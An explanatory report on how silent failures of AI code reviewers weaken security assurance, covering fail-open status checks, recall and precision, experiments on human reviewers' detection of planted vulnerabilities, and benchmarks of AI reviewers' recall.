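# What happens to security assurance when automated code reviewers silently fail

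## What does code review assure, and what is a silent failure?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Software teams do this to catch bugs, keep the code readable and spread knowledge of how the program works. They also do it for security, since a second reader may notice that an edit would let an attacker in. For a long time the second reader was a colleague. Teams later added programs that search for known mistakes and, more recently, AI reviewers, which are language-model systems that read a proposed change and comment on it, approve it or block it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer reads every proposed change at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

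When an automated reviewer breaks, it often produces an error message, but sometimes it produces nothing. A working reviewer may also post nothing about good code, so the team keeps merging. A silent failure occurs when a reviewer does not do its job and the pipeline looks the same as it would after a clean result. The harm depends on how much the reviewer was catching, how long the failure lasts, and whether people had started checking less because they had the reviewer.

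### From pull request to merge

For example, a web application might check returning visitors' logins using a token, a string the browser sends to prove an earlier sign-in. The check accepts a token if its expiry date is in the future. To support an old mobile app whose tokens have no expiry date, a developer makes a four-line edit that treats undated tokens as valid. The old app works again, but a thief who copied an undated token three years ago can now use it indefinitely.

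The developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the codebase. On GitHub, the largest host of such projects, the pull request's page shows the lines added and removed (the "diff"), the reviewers' comments and the results of automated checks. The main copy of the code usually sits on a protected branch, and GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the conditions a project can set for merging into it. The project can require a certain number of approving reviews, or approval from the "code owner" of the changed files. It can also require certain automated tests or reviews, called required checks, to report success before anyone can merge the change.

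The first check is a static analyser, a program that searches code for known faulty patterns without running it. It is good at catching things that are wrong in almost any program, such as pasting a visitor's raw input into a database query. Plenty of correct programs accept a missing date, so the analyser finds nothing wrong here and its check turns green.

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes an AI reviewer in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step checks their findings against the code's actual behavior to filter out false alarms. The system ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines, after 20 minutes on average. If none remain, the check on the pull request's page shows that the review detected no issues. Whether such a reviewer catches the token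 with no expiry date depends largely on whether it can infer that every token should expire. That rule may be in another file or not written down at all.

Last, a colleague opens the page, sees two clean results, reads the four lines and approves, perhaps without commenting (a silent approval). But there may be no human reviewer at all. Since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able to submit an approval that counts towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. But a team that requires one approval and has turned the option on for its login code could merge the edit without any human having read it, unless another rule requires human review. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells developers in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat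 Sheet* not to treat AI approval as a substitute for human review.

The developer merges, and the hole is live. A defect that gets past every reviewer and into the codebase like this is an escape.

### What a clean review is evidence of

*Security Assurance*, a glossary page from NIST, the US standards agency, lists six official definitions of the term. The most useful one is "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim has been or will be achieved. The word "justified" matters because a team can be very confident for bad reasons. In code review, security assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the reviewers have caught the vulnerabilities in a change (the defects an attacker could exploit).

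The evidence from code review is mostly an absence of objections from reviewers and of findings from tools. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a paper on how engineers should argue that a critical system can be trusted, insist that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation. If the same observation would turn up whether or not the claim were true, it supports neither. In their example of software testing, a test process is sound if the procedure and the means of judging the outcomes are sound, and if the software under test is the actual software. They then ask for a further argument that nothing else could have spoiled the test.

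Carried over to review, "no findings" is evidence only if the reviewer ran, read the right code and was able to find the fault.

GitHub can show a green check even when the reviewer never ran. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not stop a merge, even when the check is required.

A review must cover the latest version of the code and the files that matter to security. A review of yesterday's version is no evidence about lines the developer added this morning, which is why GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* says that required checks must pass on the latest commit, the most recent saved version of the change. Anthropic lets a team list paths on which its reviewer should post no findings, usually for harmless files such as machine-generated ones. If the login code happens to be under a listed path, a clean result on the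 latest commit is no evidence that the login code is secure.

Some reviewers may miss a fault because they see only the diff, which Trębacz and colleagues say often leaves out important context about the rest of the codebase. Others are designed not to report every fault they find. On GitHub, OpenAI's reviewer posts only problems in its top two grades, P0 and P1, according to *Codex code review in GitHub*. If it posts nothing, that means it found no problems in those grades.

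### Recall, precision and escapes

Suppose a team opens 1,000 pull requests in a year, and 50 of them contain one vulnerability each. The AI reviewer flags 40 pull requests. It has found the real vulnerability in 30 of them, and the other 10 are false alarms about clean code.

Recall is the share of real defects that a reviewer finds, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real defects, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The AI reviewer missed 20 vulnerabilities. If the human reviewers catch 5 of those, there are 15 escapes for the year.

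The team can easily estimate precision because someone can judge each finding the reviewer posts. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on the total number of vulnerabilities, including those nobody found, and nobody knows that number outside an invented example. A reviewer's recall can therefore fall a long way while its visible record looks as good as ever. The record may even look better, since a reviewer that posts nothing raises no false alarms.

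Designers also give up recall on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of it in exchange for precision, on the ground that developers will bypass a noisy tool. They want findings that do well on this sum:

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ is the damage that a true finding averts, $V$ is the effort of having a person check the finding, and $F$ is the harm from a false alarm. This rule seems sensible. It also means the reviewer may not report a real vulnerability because it gave the finding only a 20% probability of being correct, and the pull request's page would then look the same as if the reviewer had never detected it.

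With the invented numbers one can work out what a clean review is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby recall a measure that the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing, gave for the weight of evidence $e$ in favour of a claim $c$:

$$\log \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \neg c)}$$

Let $c$ be "this pull request has no vulnerability" and $e$ be "the AI reviewer had no findings". Of the 950 clean pull requests, 940 received no comment, so $P(e \mid c)$ is about 0.99. Of the 50 vulnerable ones, 20 received no comment, so $P(e \mid \neg c)$ is 0.4. The reviewer was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to have no findings on a clean pull request as on a vulnerable one. Overall, 5% of pull requests were vulnerable, but only about 2% of those without a comment (20 of 960) were. This reduction in risk is useful, but it is far from the guarantee of safety that Trębacz and colleagues fear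 teams will take a clean review to be.

Now suppose the reviewer has stopped working but its check still turns green. Every pull request passes without comment, whether or not it is vulnerable, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A green check then leaves the chance of a vulnerability at 5%, the same as before the review.

Several passing reviews give more assurance than one only to the extent that the reviewers would miss different problems. OWASP makes this point about tests, saying that a pass gives "no independent assurance" if the agent that wrote the code also wrote its test suite.

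### Four situations behind one green check

Go back to the login edit and imagine that the AI reviewer's check is green. At least four different things may have happened.

1. **The reviewer worked and the code is clean.** The developer had, say, given the old app's tokens an expiry date after all.
2. **The reviewer worked and missed the fault.** With a recall of 60% this happens to two vulnerabilities in five. It is a limitation, and a team that knows the recall can plan around it.
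3. **The reviewer worked in a degraded state.** It ran, but on half the files, or with a weaker model, or with too little time. Recall may have dropped from 60% to 20% without anyone having decided that it should.
4. **The reviewer did not work at all.** Recall is zero.

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated release gate that passed builds based on checks it had never run. The underlying error, according to Jeon, is that people, and the rules they write into software, take "no violation was observed" to mean "no violation occurred". Jeon points out that such checks report only two values, pass and violation, when there are three possible states. The remedy is to add a third value, "unable to determine", and count it as a failure.

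A third value would distinguish a reviewer that did not run from one that ran and found nothing. It would not distinguish clean code from code with a missed fault, because nobody knows at merge time which it is. A degraded reviewer does run and has a result to report, so a third value helps in that case only if something in the pipeline measures how much of the review it completed.

### Silent failures and known outages

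In a known outage, the reviewer also fails to do its job, but the people who rely on it are told. On 15 December 2025, 47% of Copilot review requests failed for a little over three hours. GitHub's *Copilot Code Review is degraded, and not returning responses to users* (2025) records that the people affected saw a message saying that Copilot had hit an error and could not review the pull request, and that they could ask again. OpenAI likewise posted a public notice, *Elevated Errors in Codex Review* (2026), when its reviewer had problems in July 2026. A developer who sees such a message can wait or read the login code more carefully, though whether developers do so is an empirical question.

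GitHub's response to the Copilot outage could have introduced a less visible problem. To get reviews moving again, GitHub temporarily bypassed fix suggestions and changed the model's configuration to make it faster. According to GitHub, the other requests completed successfully throughout the incident. Its incident report does not cover whether the faster configuration found as many faults as the old one. It may have, but a user would have seen an ordinary review either way.

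Whether a failure is silent can also depend on which part of the result is read. When Anthropic's reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the title of its check changes to show the failure, but the check's formal conclusion is "neutral", just as it is after a clean review. The failure is therefore visible to a person who reads the title, but silent to someone who only glances at the icons or a script that reads only the conclusion.

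*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" for a different problem, in which an AI agent writes vulnerable code that passes its tests. In this report, the term always refers to a failure of the reviewer.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a check cannot run, the pipeline either lets the waiting change through, which is called failing open, or holds it back, which is called failing closed. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a weakness under *CWE-636*. MITRE attributes it to a wish to "fail functional", to keep things running and support costs low, and warns that at the least it gives administrators a false sense of security.

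Even so, AI reviewers mostly fail open. The table compares Anthropic's reviewer with CodeRabbit's and Sentry's. The information on CodeRabbit comes from its *Configuration V2 reference* and covers the plain commit status that the product posts on several platforms. The information on Sentry comes from *Code Review*, the manual for a product that Sentry is withdrawing on 8 December 2026.

| Reviewer | Nothing found | Review crashed | Can the crash hold up a merge? |
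|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Neutral | Neutral, with a different title | No |
| CodeRabbit, default setting | Successful | Successful, with the error in the description | No |
| CodeRabbit, with failure reporting switched on | Successful | Failed | Yes, if the check is required |
| Sentry | Success | Error in one passage of the manual, neutral in another | Only if the check is required and reports an error |

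On GitHub, making the AI reviewer's check a required one does not block a merge when the result is neutral, because a status of successful, skipped or neutral satisfies a required check. GitHub also offers "failure" and "timed out" as conclusions, which usually mean that somebody has to look before the merge, but the makers of the reviewers have chosen "neutral". Anthropic suggests that teams who want a stricter gate write their own, by reading the count of serious findings from the check's output. Those teams then have to decide what their script should do when there is no count.

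There is a decent case for failing open. Sentry recommends keeping its check optional, because otherwise a disruption to its service would stop customers from merging anything, including urgent security fixes. People also learn to bypass a gate that often blocks good work for reasons unrelated to the code. The argument seems right for a documentation fix but is much weaker for a change to login code, where a few hours' delay usually does less harm than a vulnerability that lets attackers in.

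A team also doesn't have to make the same choice for everything. CodeRabbit's status check fails open by default, but if a team has turned on automatic approvals and set a risk limit, the product withholds its approval when the risk assessment is missing, failed or out of date.

Failing closed works only if something registers the failure. CodeRabbit never counts a review as failed when it stops at a rate limit, a cap on how much the service will process, even with failure reporting switched on. A reviewer that reads the wrong folder and returns an empty list of findings raises no error, so the login edit merges under either setting.

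## How many vulnerabilities do human reviewers catch?

If an AI reviewer silently stops working, the person who reviews the change next may be its only working reviewer. In the previous section's invented example, human reviewers caught 5 of the 20 vulnerabilities that the AI reviewer had missed. In experiments with real reviewers who had no AI help, the share who found a given vulnerability has ranged from 3% to 81%, depending on the vulnerability and whether anyone had told them to look for one.

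### Experiments with planted flaws

The most direct way to measure recall is to give reviewers code whose flaws the experimenter already knows. In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report suspected flaws.

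Those developers knew they were doing a security review, but most reviewers are not told to do one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) therefore hid the purpose of their experiment. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. Each participant's code contained one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random, and both existed because the program did not check what the user typed. For 80 participants, the program pasted the user's text into a database query, so an attacker could type in commands (an SQL injection). For the other 66, the program accepted any quantity, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number.

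Only 21% of reviewers found the unchecked quantity, while 65% found the SQL injection, even though the two flaws have the same root cause and much the same fix. (The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked quantity, but its count is 14 out of 66.) Security textbooks cover SQL injection, and a reviewer can recognise it from the shape of the query. An attack that enters a negative quantity has no familiar pattern, so the reviewer has to work it out.

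Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. The other 60 people missed the vulnerability again.

A second look might help even without a warning, and the experiment had no group that looked again without one. One result suggests that the warning may have mattered, however. The experimenters had also planted an ordinary bug, which 76 people found on the first look. Nobody who had missed it reported it on the second, as one would expect if the warning had led them to look for one particular kind of problem, although they may have noticed the bug without reporting it.

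### What reviewers are looking for

Several people who found the flaw on the second look said they had first been checking for good programming practice or correctness. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation with separate groups in *Less is More*. They gave 150 people 160 lines of code that registers users of a web service. The code had two flaws. It wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling algorithm that attackers can now break.

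One group of 33 received no special instructions. A second group, of 41, learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the second group's instructions and a checklist. For 35 people, the checklist had 22 questions adapted from OWASP's review guide. For the other 41, it had seven, all relevant to the code they were reviewing.

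The table shows both experiments. In the 2021 rows, the last column adds what the same people found when they looked again after a warning. The 2022 rows compare the first group with the second, which had instructions but no checklist.

| Vulnerability | Experiment | Found without a security prompt | Found with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 2021 | 65% | 81% |
| Unchecked quantity | 2021 | 21% | 32% |
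| Weak password scrambling (MD5) | 2022 | 21% | 61% |
| Password written to an error log | 2022 | 3% | 46% |

In the 2022 experiment's headline result, instructed reviewers were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability. That number is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of finding the flaw divided by the chance of missing it. Across both flaws, the uninstructed group made 8 of 66 possible detections (12%), and the three instructed groups made 127 of 234 (54%). The odds rose more than eightfold, while the probability rose about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for an intervention that takes so little effort.

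The checklists did not significantly improve detection over instructions alone. All three instructed groups found the leaked password 46% of the time. For MD5, the figures were 61% with instructions alone, 57% with the long checklist and 68% with the short one. With around 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the short checklist was about as favourable a test as possible, because it was written for the specific change under review, and no real team has such a checklist.

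One reason may be that a checklist reminds reviewers to look for a problem but doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize it. One participant with a checklist considered the scrambling algorithm and concluded that MD5 was a good choice. Participants who missed MD5 despite having instructions also usually attributed it to a lack of knowledge.

Outside experiments, reviewers seem to think about security less than they say they do. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked which issues they focused on in review, 9 mentioned security. After the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always considered it. The first answer is probably closer to the truth, since it fits how uninstructed reviewers behaved in the experiments.

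Some reviewers also believe security is somebody else's job. One uninstructed participant who missed MD5 had assumed "there would be some separate security assessment", but the experiment had none. In a pipeline with an AI reviewer, the green check would give that person a much better reason to assume this.

### Which vulnerabilities escape from real projects

The volunteers in these experiments read unfamiliar code with nothing at stake. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) instead examined past reviews in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. It used a case-control design, a method from medicine in which researchers compare the histories of people with a disease and people without it.

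To find vulnerabilities that reviewers caught, the researchers searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words, such as "overflow" or "attack". They read the matches and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer pointed out a real vulnerability and the code's author accepted the point. To find vulnerabilities that reviewers missed, they took 239 security bugs that the project later fixed and traced each one through the code's history to the changes that introduced it, which gave them 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

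The two groups contained very different kinds of fault. These are some of the larger differences:

| Kind of fault | Caught | Escaped | Caught, as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 | 79% |
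| Poor access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its expiry or release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

According to Paul and colleagues, reviewers tended to catch faults they could see in a few lines of code and to miss those that show up only when the program runs or that can be recognized only by someone who understands more of the program. The low figure for input checking agrees with the experiment on the unchecked quantity. The login edit from the previous section is only four lines long, but it is an authentication fault, a kind that reviewers mostly missed.

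Some of the contrast may come from how the sample was built. A reviewer can object to a dangerous function whether or not an attacker could exploit it, while a bug tracker mostly lists faults that somebody later found to matter. So the 100% in the first row doesn't mean that Chromium OS reviewers catch every dangerous function, and the order of the rows is more believable than the percentages.

Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model of what distinguished reviews that caught a vulnerability from those that missed one. The strongest predictor was the number of directories (folders) the change touched, with vulnerabilities more likely to be missed when there were more. Reviewers did better on files they had often reviewed before and when the review stayed open longer. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

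Two of the other predictors are more surprising. The odds of catching a vulnerability were about four and a half times as high when the change was a bug fix, which Paul and colleagues attribute to extra caution. If they are right, the words "bug fix" at the top of a change have some of the effect of a security instruction, because they remind the reviewer that things can go wrong. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a vulnerability. This could be because of fatigue or haste, or because ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to spot security problems, but the data can't show which.

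Data from Microsoft also suggest that reviewers do better when they know the code and the change is small. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that developers found only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the third time the reviewer worked on it. The share of useful comments also fell when a change included 20 or more files. Useful comments aren't always about defects, but a reviewer who makes few of them is probably not good at finding vulnerabilities.

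### What the comments are about

Czerwonka and colleagues doubt that code review mainly finds bugs. At Microsoft, only about 15% of review comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half were about maintainability, or how easy the code will be to work with later. Because developers spent about six hours a week reviewing, they argue that teams should be more selective about when and how they review code.

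Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, points out that the share of comments about defects is not the same as the share of defects found. If reviews drew four comments each on average, 15% of comments would amount to six possible defects in every ten reviews, which is a lot. A reviewer could also find every bug in a change and still write mostly about variable names. The reply is right, and the Microsoft figure doesn't measure recall. It does indicate where reviewers' attention goes, and the experiments show that attention matters a great deal.

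The same caution applies to counts of security comments. *SeRe* (2026), which introduces a dataset of security-related reviews, cites a finding by di Biase and colleagues that about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project addressed security. In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) found an even smaller share in four projects from OpenStack, which makes cloud software, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They used keywords to narrow 432,585 comments to 20,995, read those, and found 614 that identified a security defect, or about one in 700 of the original comments.

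Reviewers, rather than the developers who wrote the changes, raised 539 of the 614. Of these, 39% concerned race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first, and 23% concerned crashes. None concerned SQL injection, but the comments alone are not enough to tell whether the projects had no such vulnerabilities or their reviewers missed them all.

Yu and colleagues also tracked what happened after reviewers raised a defect, which most studies of detection leave out. Developers resolved 66% of these defects, by fixing the code or abandoning the change. They left 30% unresolved, and the outcome of the rest was unclear. Developers resolved 81% of defects when the reviewer proposed a specific fix, compared with 60% when the reviewer only pointed out the problem.

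The most common reason people gave for leaving a defect alone was that it wasn't worth fixing at the time, followed by disagreement between author and reviewer. Some of those disagreements were about whether the defect existed, so the unresolved 30% surely includes false alarms. It also includes real defects that a person noticed and the team merged anyway. A reviewer's recall is therefore an upper limit on the protection the review provides.

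### Does more review go with fewer defects?

Another approach is to measure whether well-reviewed code turns out better, rather than count individual catches. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) examined this in Qt and two other open-source projects, VTK and ITK. It found that software quality was significantly linked to review coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed), participation (how involved the reviewers were) and the reviewers' expertise. The team's first analysis of these projects estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five.

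*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found broadly the same pattern across the research it covered. Greater participation, reviewing experience and familiarity with the project were each associated with fewer defects after release.

But neglected code differs from well-reviewed code in other ways too. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and then on Google Chrome. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other variables the model included. Models without review measures predicted defects as well or better. The strongest predictors were a component's earlier defects, its size and who had written it.

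Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how the measures related to one another and found no direct link between review and later defects. For example, changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a long history of defects, which may continue whether or not anyone discusses the next change. The researchers shared their results with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional measures.

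This seriously weakens the field evidence, but it doesn't show that review is useless. Chrome requires a review for every change, so the comparison there is only between more and less thorough review. Despite their limits, the experiments clearly show that people find some vulnerabilities by reading code.

*SeRe* summarises a study by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 open-source projects, which found that thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but that the number of reviewers had little impact. The first result has the weakness that Krutauz and colleagues exposed, since a team that reviews carefully probably writes carefully too. The second matches the finding from Chromium OS, and may arise because reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If two reviewers each had an independent 21% chance of finding the unchecked quantity, at least one would find it 38% of the time. But if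 both are reading for correctness and neither is thinking about attackers, the second adds much less.

### Why there is no single figure for recall

The Chromium OS data contain 516 catches and 374 escapes, but the 58% that are catches can't be used to estimate the share of vulnerabilities human reviewers catch, because it depends on how the researchers assembled the two groups. They found the catches through a keyword search of eight years of comments, and a longer list of keywords would have produced more. The escapes come from bugs that somebody later discovered, reported and fixed, so the count omits vulnerabilities still in the code. One bug could also count as several escapes if several changes had contributed to it. The data are still suitable for comparing the two groups, which is the purpose of a case-control study.

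Mining a project's review comments finds only the vulnerabilities that reviewers caught. Besides the OpenStack and Qt study, *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. A rate this low could mean that reviewers miss nearly all vulnerabilities or that vulnerabilities are rare.

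The total number of vulnerabilities is known only in the experiments, where the experimenters chose which flaws to plant. The average detection rate depends on that choice, so it doesn't describe reviewers in general. The four unprompted rates in the earlier table average about 28%, but the average would drop to about 17% if the SQL injection were replaced with a second flaw as hard to spot as the unchecked quantity.

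It is also unclear whether reviewers do better or worse at work than in an experiment. At work they know the code, and Braz and colleagues note that higher stakes make people more attentive. But real changes are often larger than 160 lines, and every change in the experiments contained a vulnerability, whereas a working reviewer may go weeks without encountering one.

A team estimating how much protection its human reviewers would provide if the AI reviewer failed should use a separate range for each kind of vulnerability. It is reasonable to assume that a reviewer would find a textbook flaw in a short change about two times in three. For a missing check that a reviewer would notice only by imagining an attack, one time in five is a generous estimate unless someone has asked the reviewer to look for security problems.

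## How many bugs and vulnerabilities do AI reviewers catch when they work?

In recent tests on open-source code, the strongest AI reviewers found between 70% and 80% of the known bugs or vulnerabilities. They did worse on large private codebases, and would do much worse if the developer read only their first comment. These detection rates limit how much protection a team can lose when its reviewer silently fails.

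### How CRBugBench traces bugs to pull requests

The experiments on human reviewers used planted flaws. Tests of AI reviewers more often use real bugs, so researchers first have to work out which pull request introduced each one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 popular open-source projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

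The researchers built half of the open-source tasks from bugs that human reviewers had caught before merge. They collected 1.4 million discussion threads from past pull requests, sampled each project's threads, and used a language model to discard comments about style, naming and other things that weren't bugs. In these tasks, the AI reviewer reads the version of the code that the human reviewer commented on.

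For the other half, they started from pull requests that fixed a bug after it had been merged. They used the project's history to find the earlier pull request that had last modified the lines each fix changed or deleted. A language model then checked each match, because the earlier pull request may only have tidied up a line that was already wrong. The researchers also examined 40 of the final bugs themselves and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

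The AI reviewer gets the code, the change, and the pull request's title and description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It can search and run the code, and it lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models then vote on whether a finding matches the known bug. The main measure is recall in the top five findings, the share of tasks in which at least one of the first five findings identifies the bug.

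### What the models found

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall on the open-source tasks, at 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, reached 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

| Model | Findings per review | Recall, first finding only | Recall, top five findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 sol (OpenAI) | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |
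| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

Much of the improvement comes from longer reviews. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 raises recall by 24 points for a developer who reads five findings, but by six points for one who reads only the first. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so it doesn't show how many of the extra findings are false alarms.

Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before merge and 64.2% of those that humans found only later. Yang, He and colleagues also give a recall of 50% for humans alone and 82.1% for humans and Opus 5 together. The 50% reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, not how good human reviewers are. They chose 500 bugs that humans had caught before merge and 500 that humans had missed until later. With 800 of the first kind and 200 of the second, the human figure would have been 80%. The researchers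 say they came across the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, but they sampled each kind separately, and neither half includes bugs that nobody has found yet.

The combined figure follows from the same choice:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.642 = 0.821$$

The most informative result is therefore that the AI reviewer would have caught 64.2% of the bugs that got past human reviewers and later came to light. It also missed about a fifth of the bugs that humans caught, so human review was contributing too.

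### Where recall falls

On the private repositories, recall fell by up to 25.5%. These repositories are much larger, averaging more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, but this difference accounts for just a fifth of the drop in recall. Some of the rest may come from specialised knowledge that the models lack, and some from training, since the open-source projects may have been in the models' training data, while the private code was not. A company considering an AI reviewer should probably expect recall closer to the private result.

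Yang, He and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate which features of a task made a bug harder to catch. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. They fell by about 41% with each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size, and fell further when a change mixed source code, tests and configuration. Repository size made no clear difference once the model controlled for the size of the change.

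AI reviewers also did worse on bug fixes, where their odds of success were about half those on new features. By contrast, human reviewers in Chromium OS were much more likely to catch a vulnerability when the change was a bug fix. The researchers suspect that AI reviewers focus more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break.

AI reviewers usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. In runs by six leading models, the reviewer opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time, commented on that file 80.2% of the time, and identified the bug 56.2% of the time. Reviewers seldom ran the code (about 8% of their steps), and they sometimes accepted the author's description of it. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had described it as correct in both a code comment and the pull request's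 description.

The login edit from the first section is short, but it would still be a difficult case because it repairs an old app and its description would give a sensible reason for accepting undated tokens.

### Recall on vulnerabilities

CRBugBench sorts bugs by the kind of harm they do. Usability bugs were harder to catch than functional ones, but the discussion gives no recall for security bugs and the benchmark includes no model newer than Opus 5. A separate benchmark, SecPRBench, reports recall for security bugs and includes newer models. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built it from 265 changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL.

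To confirm that a change had introduced the vulnerability, the researchers in most cases ran the same attack on three versions of the code: before the change, after it, and with the later repair added. The attack had to succeed on the second version and fail on the other two. People decided the 48 cases that automatic checks couldn't settle. A reviewer gets credit only if it explains the cause of the vulnerability, so a vague warning about the right line gets no credit.

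The table shows six of the nine set-ups that ran on all 265 changes. A report is empty when the reviewer had no findings.

| Reviewer | Recall | Empty reports, out of 265 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 78.1% | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol (OpenAI) | 76.2% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 74.0% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 sol with OpenAI's Codex Security plugin | 47.5% | 72 |
| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | 32.5% | 53 |

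The differences among the top three are not statistically significant. The improvement from one OpenAI model to the next is much clearer. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Any recall figure for an AI reviewer can therefore go out of date within months.

All 265 changes contained a vulnerability, so each empty report was a false all-clear. On a pull request's page, an empty report would look the same as the output of a reviewer that had stopped working. The strongest models rarely gave empty reports, but GPT-5.6 sol with the security plugin gave one for 27% of the changes.

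In 68% of misses, the reviewer commented on a file that held the flaw but described some other problem. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), cited by Yang, Yang and colleagues, describes a related weakness in scoring. It found that reviewers often block a pull request without identifying its actual flaw. A wrong diagnosis might still help if it leads a developer to read the right function carefully, but it could also do harm if the developer fixes the problem in the comment and assumes the code is now safe.

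Recall was nearly three in four for memory-handling errors but only about half for logic errors, such as the login edit. It was also lower for flaws whose cause was spread over several files. All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, far more than expected if their mistakes were independent. A second AI reviewer therefore catches fewer additional vulnerabilities than its own recall would suggest.

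All these vulnerabilities were in systems code written in C, C++ or Rust, so the results may not carry over to web applications. Detection rates measured on accidental bugs also may not hold against an attacker who is trying to get a flaw past the reviewer.

### Security reviews and ordinary reviews

SecPRBench tests reviewers specifically on security. In the human experiments, just mentioning security made people several times more likely to detect some flaws, so it is worth knowing how much attention AI reviewers give security in everyday use.

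Meta's AI reviewer seems to have caught very few security problems in early 2026. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) classified 2,000 of its comments and found that 2.0% concerned security, while nearly half concerned coding conventions and design. Among human comments, 19.1% concerned security. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the human comments all came from reviews that had led to code changes, while the AI comments included those that developers ignored. Among the AI comments that developers acted on, 20.1% concerned security, so developers seem willing to take security advice from the AI reviewer, although it rarely offered any.

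Maddila and colleagues also measured this reviewer's recall on changes with known problems and found it was 3.3%, or 9.7% after a redesign. These figures are far below CRBugBench's partly because a finding counted only if it matched a human reviewer's comment, so they measure agreement with human reviewers more than how many bugs the system can find.

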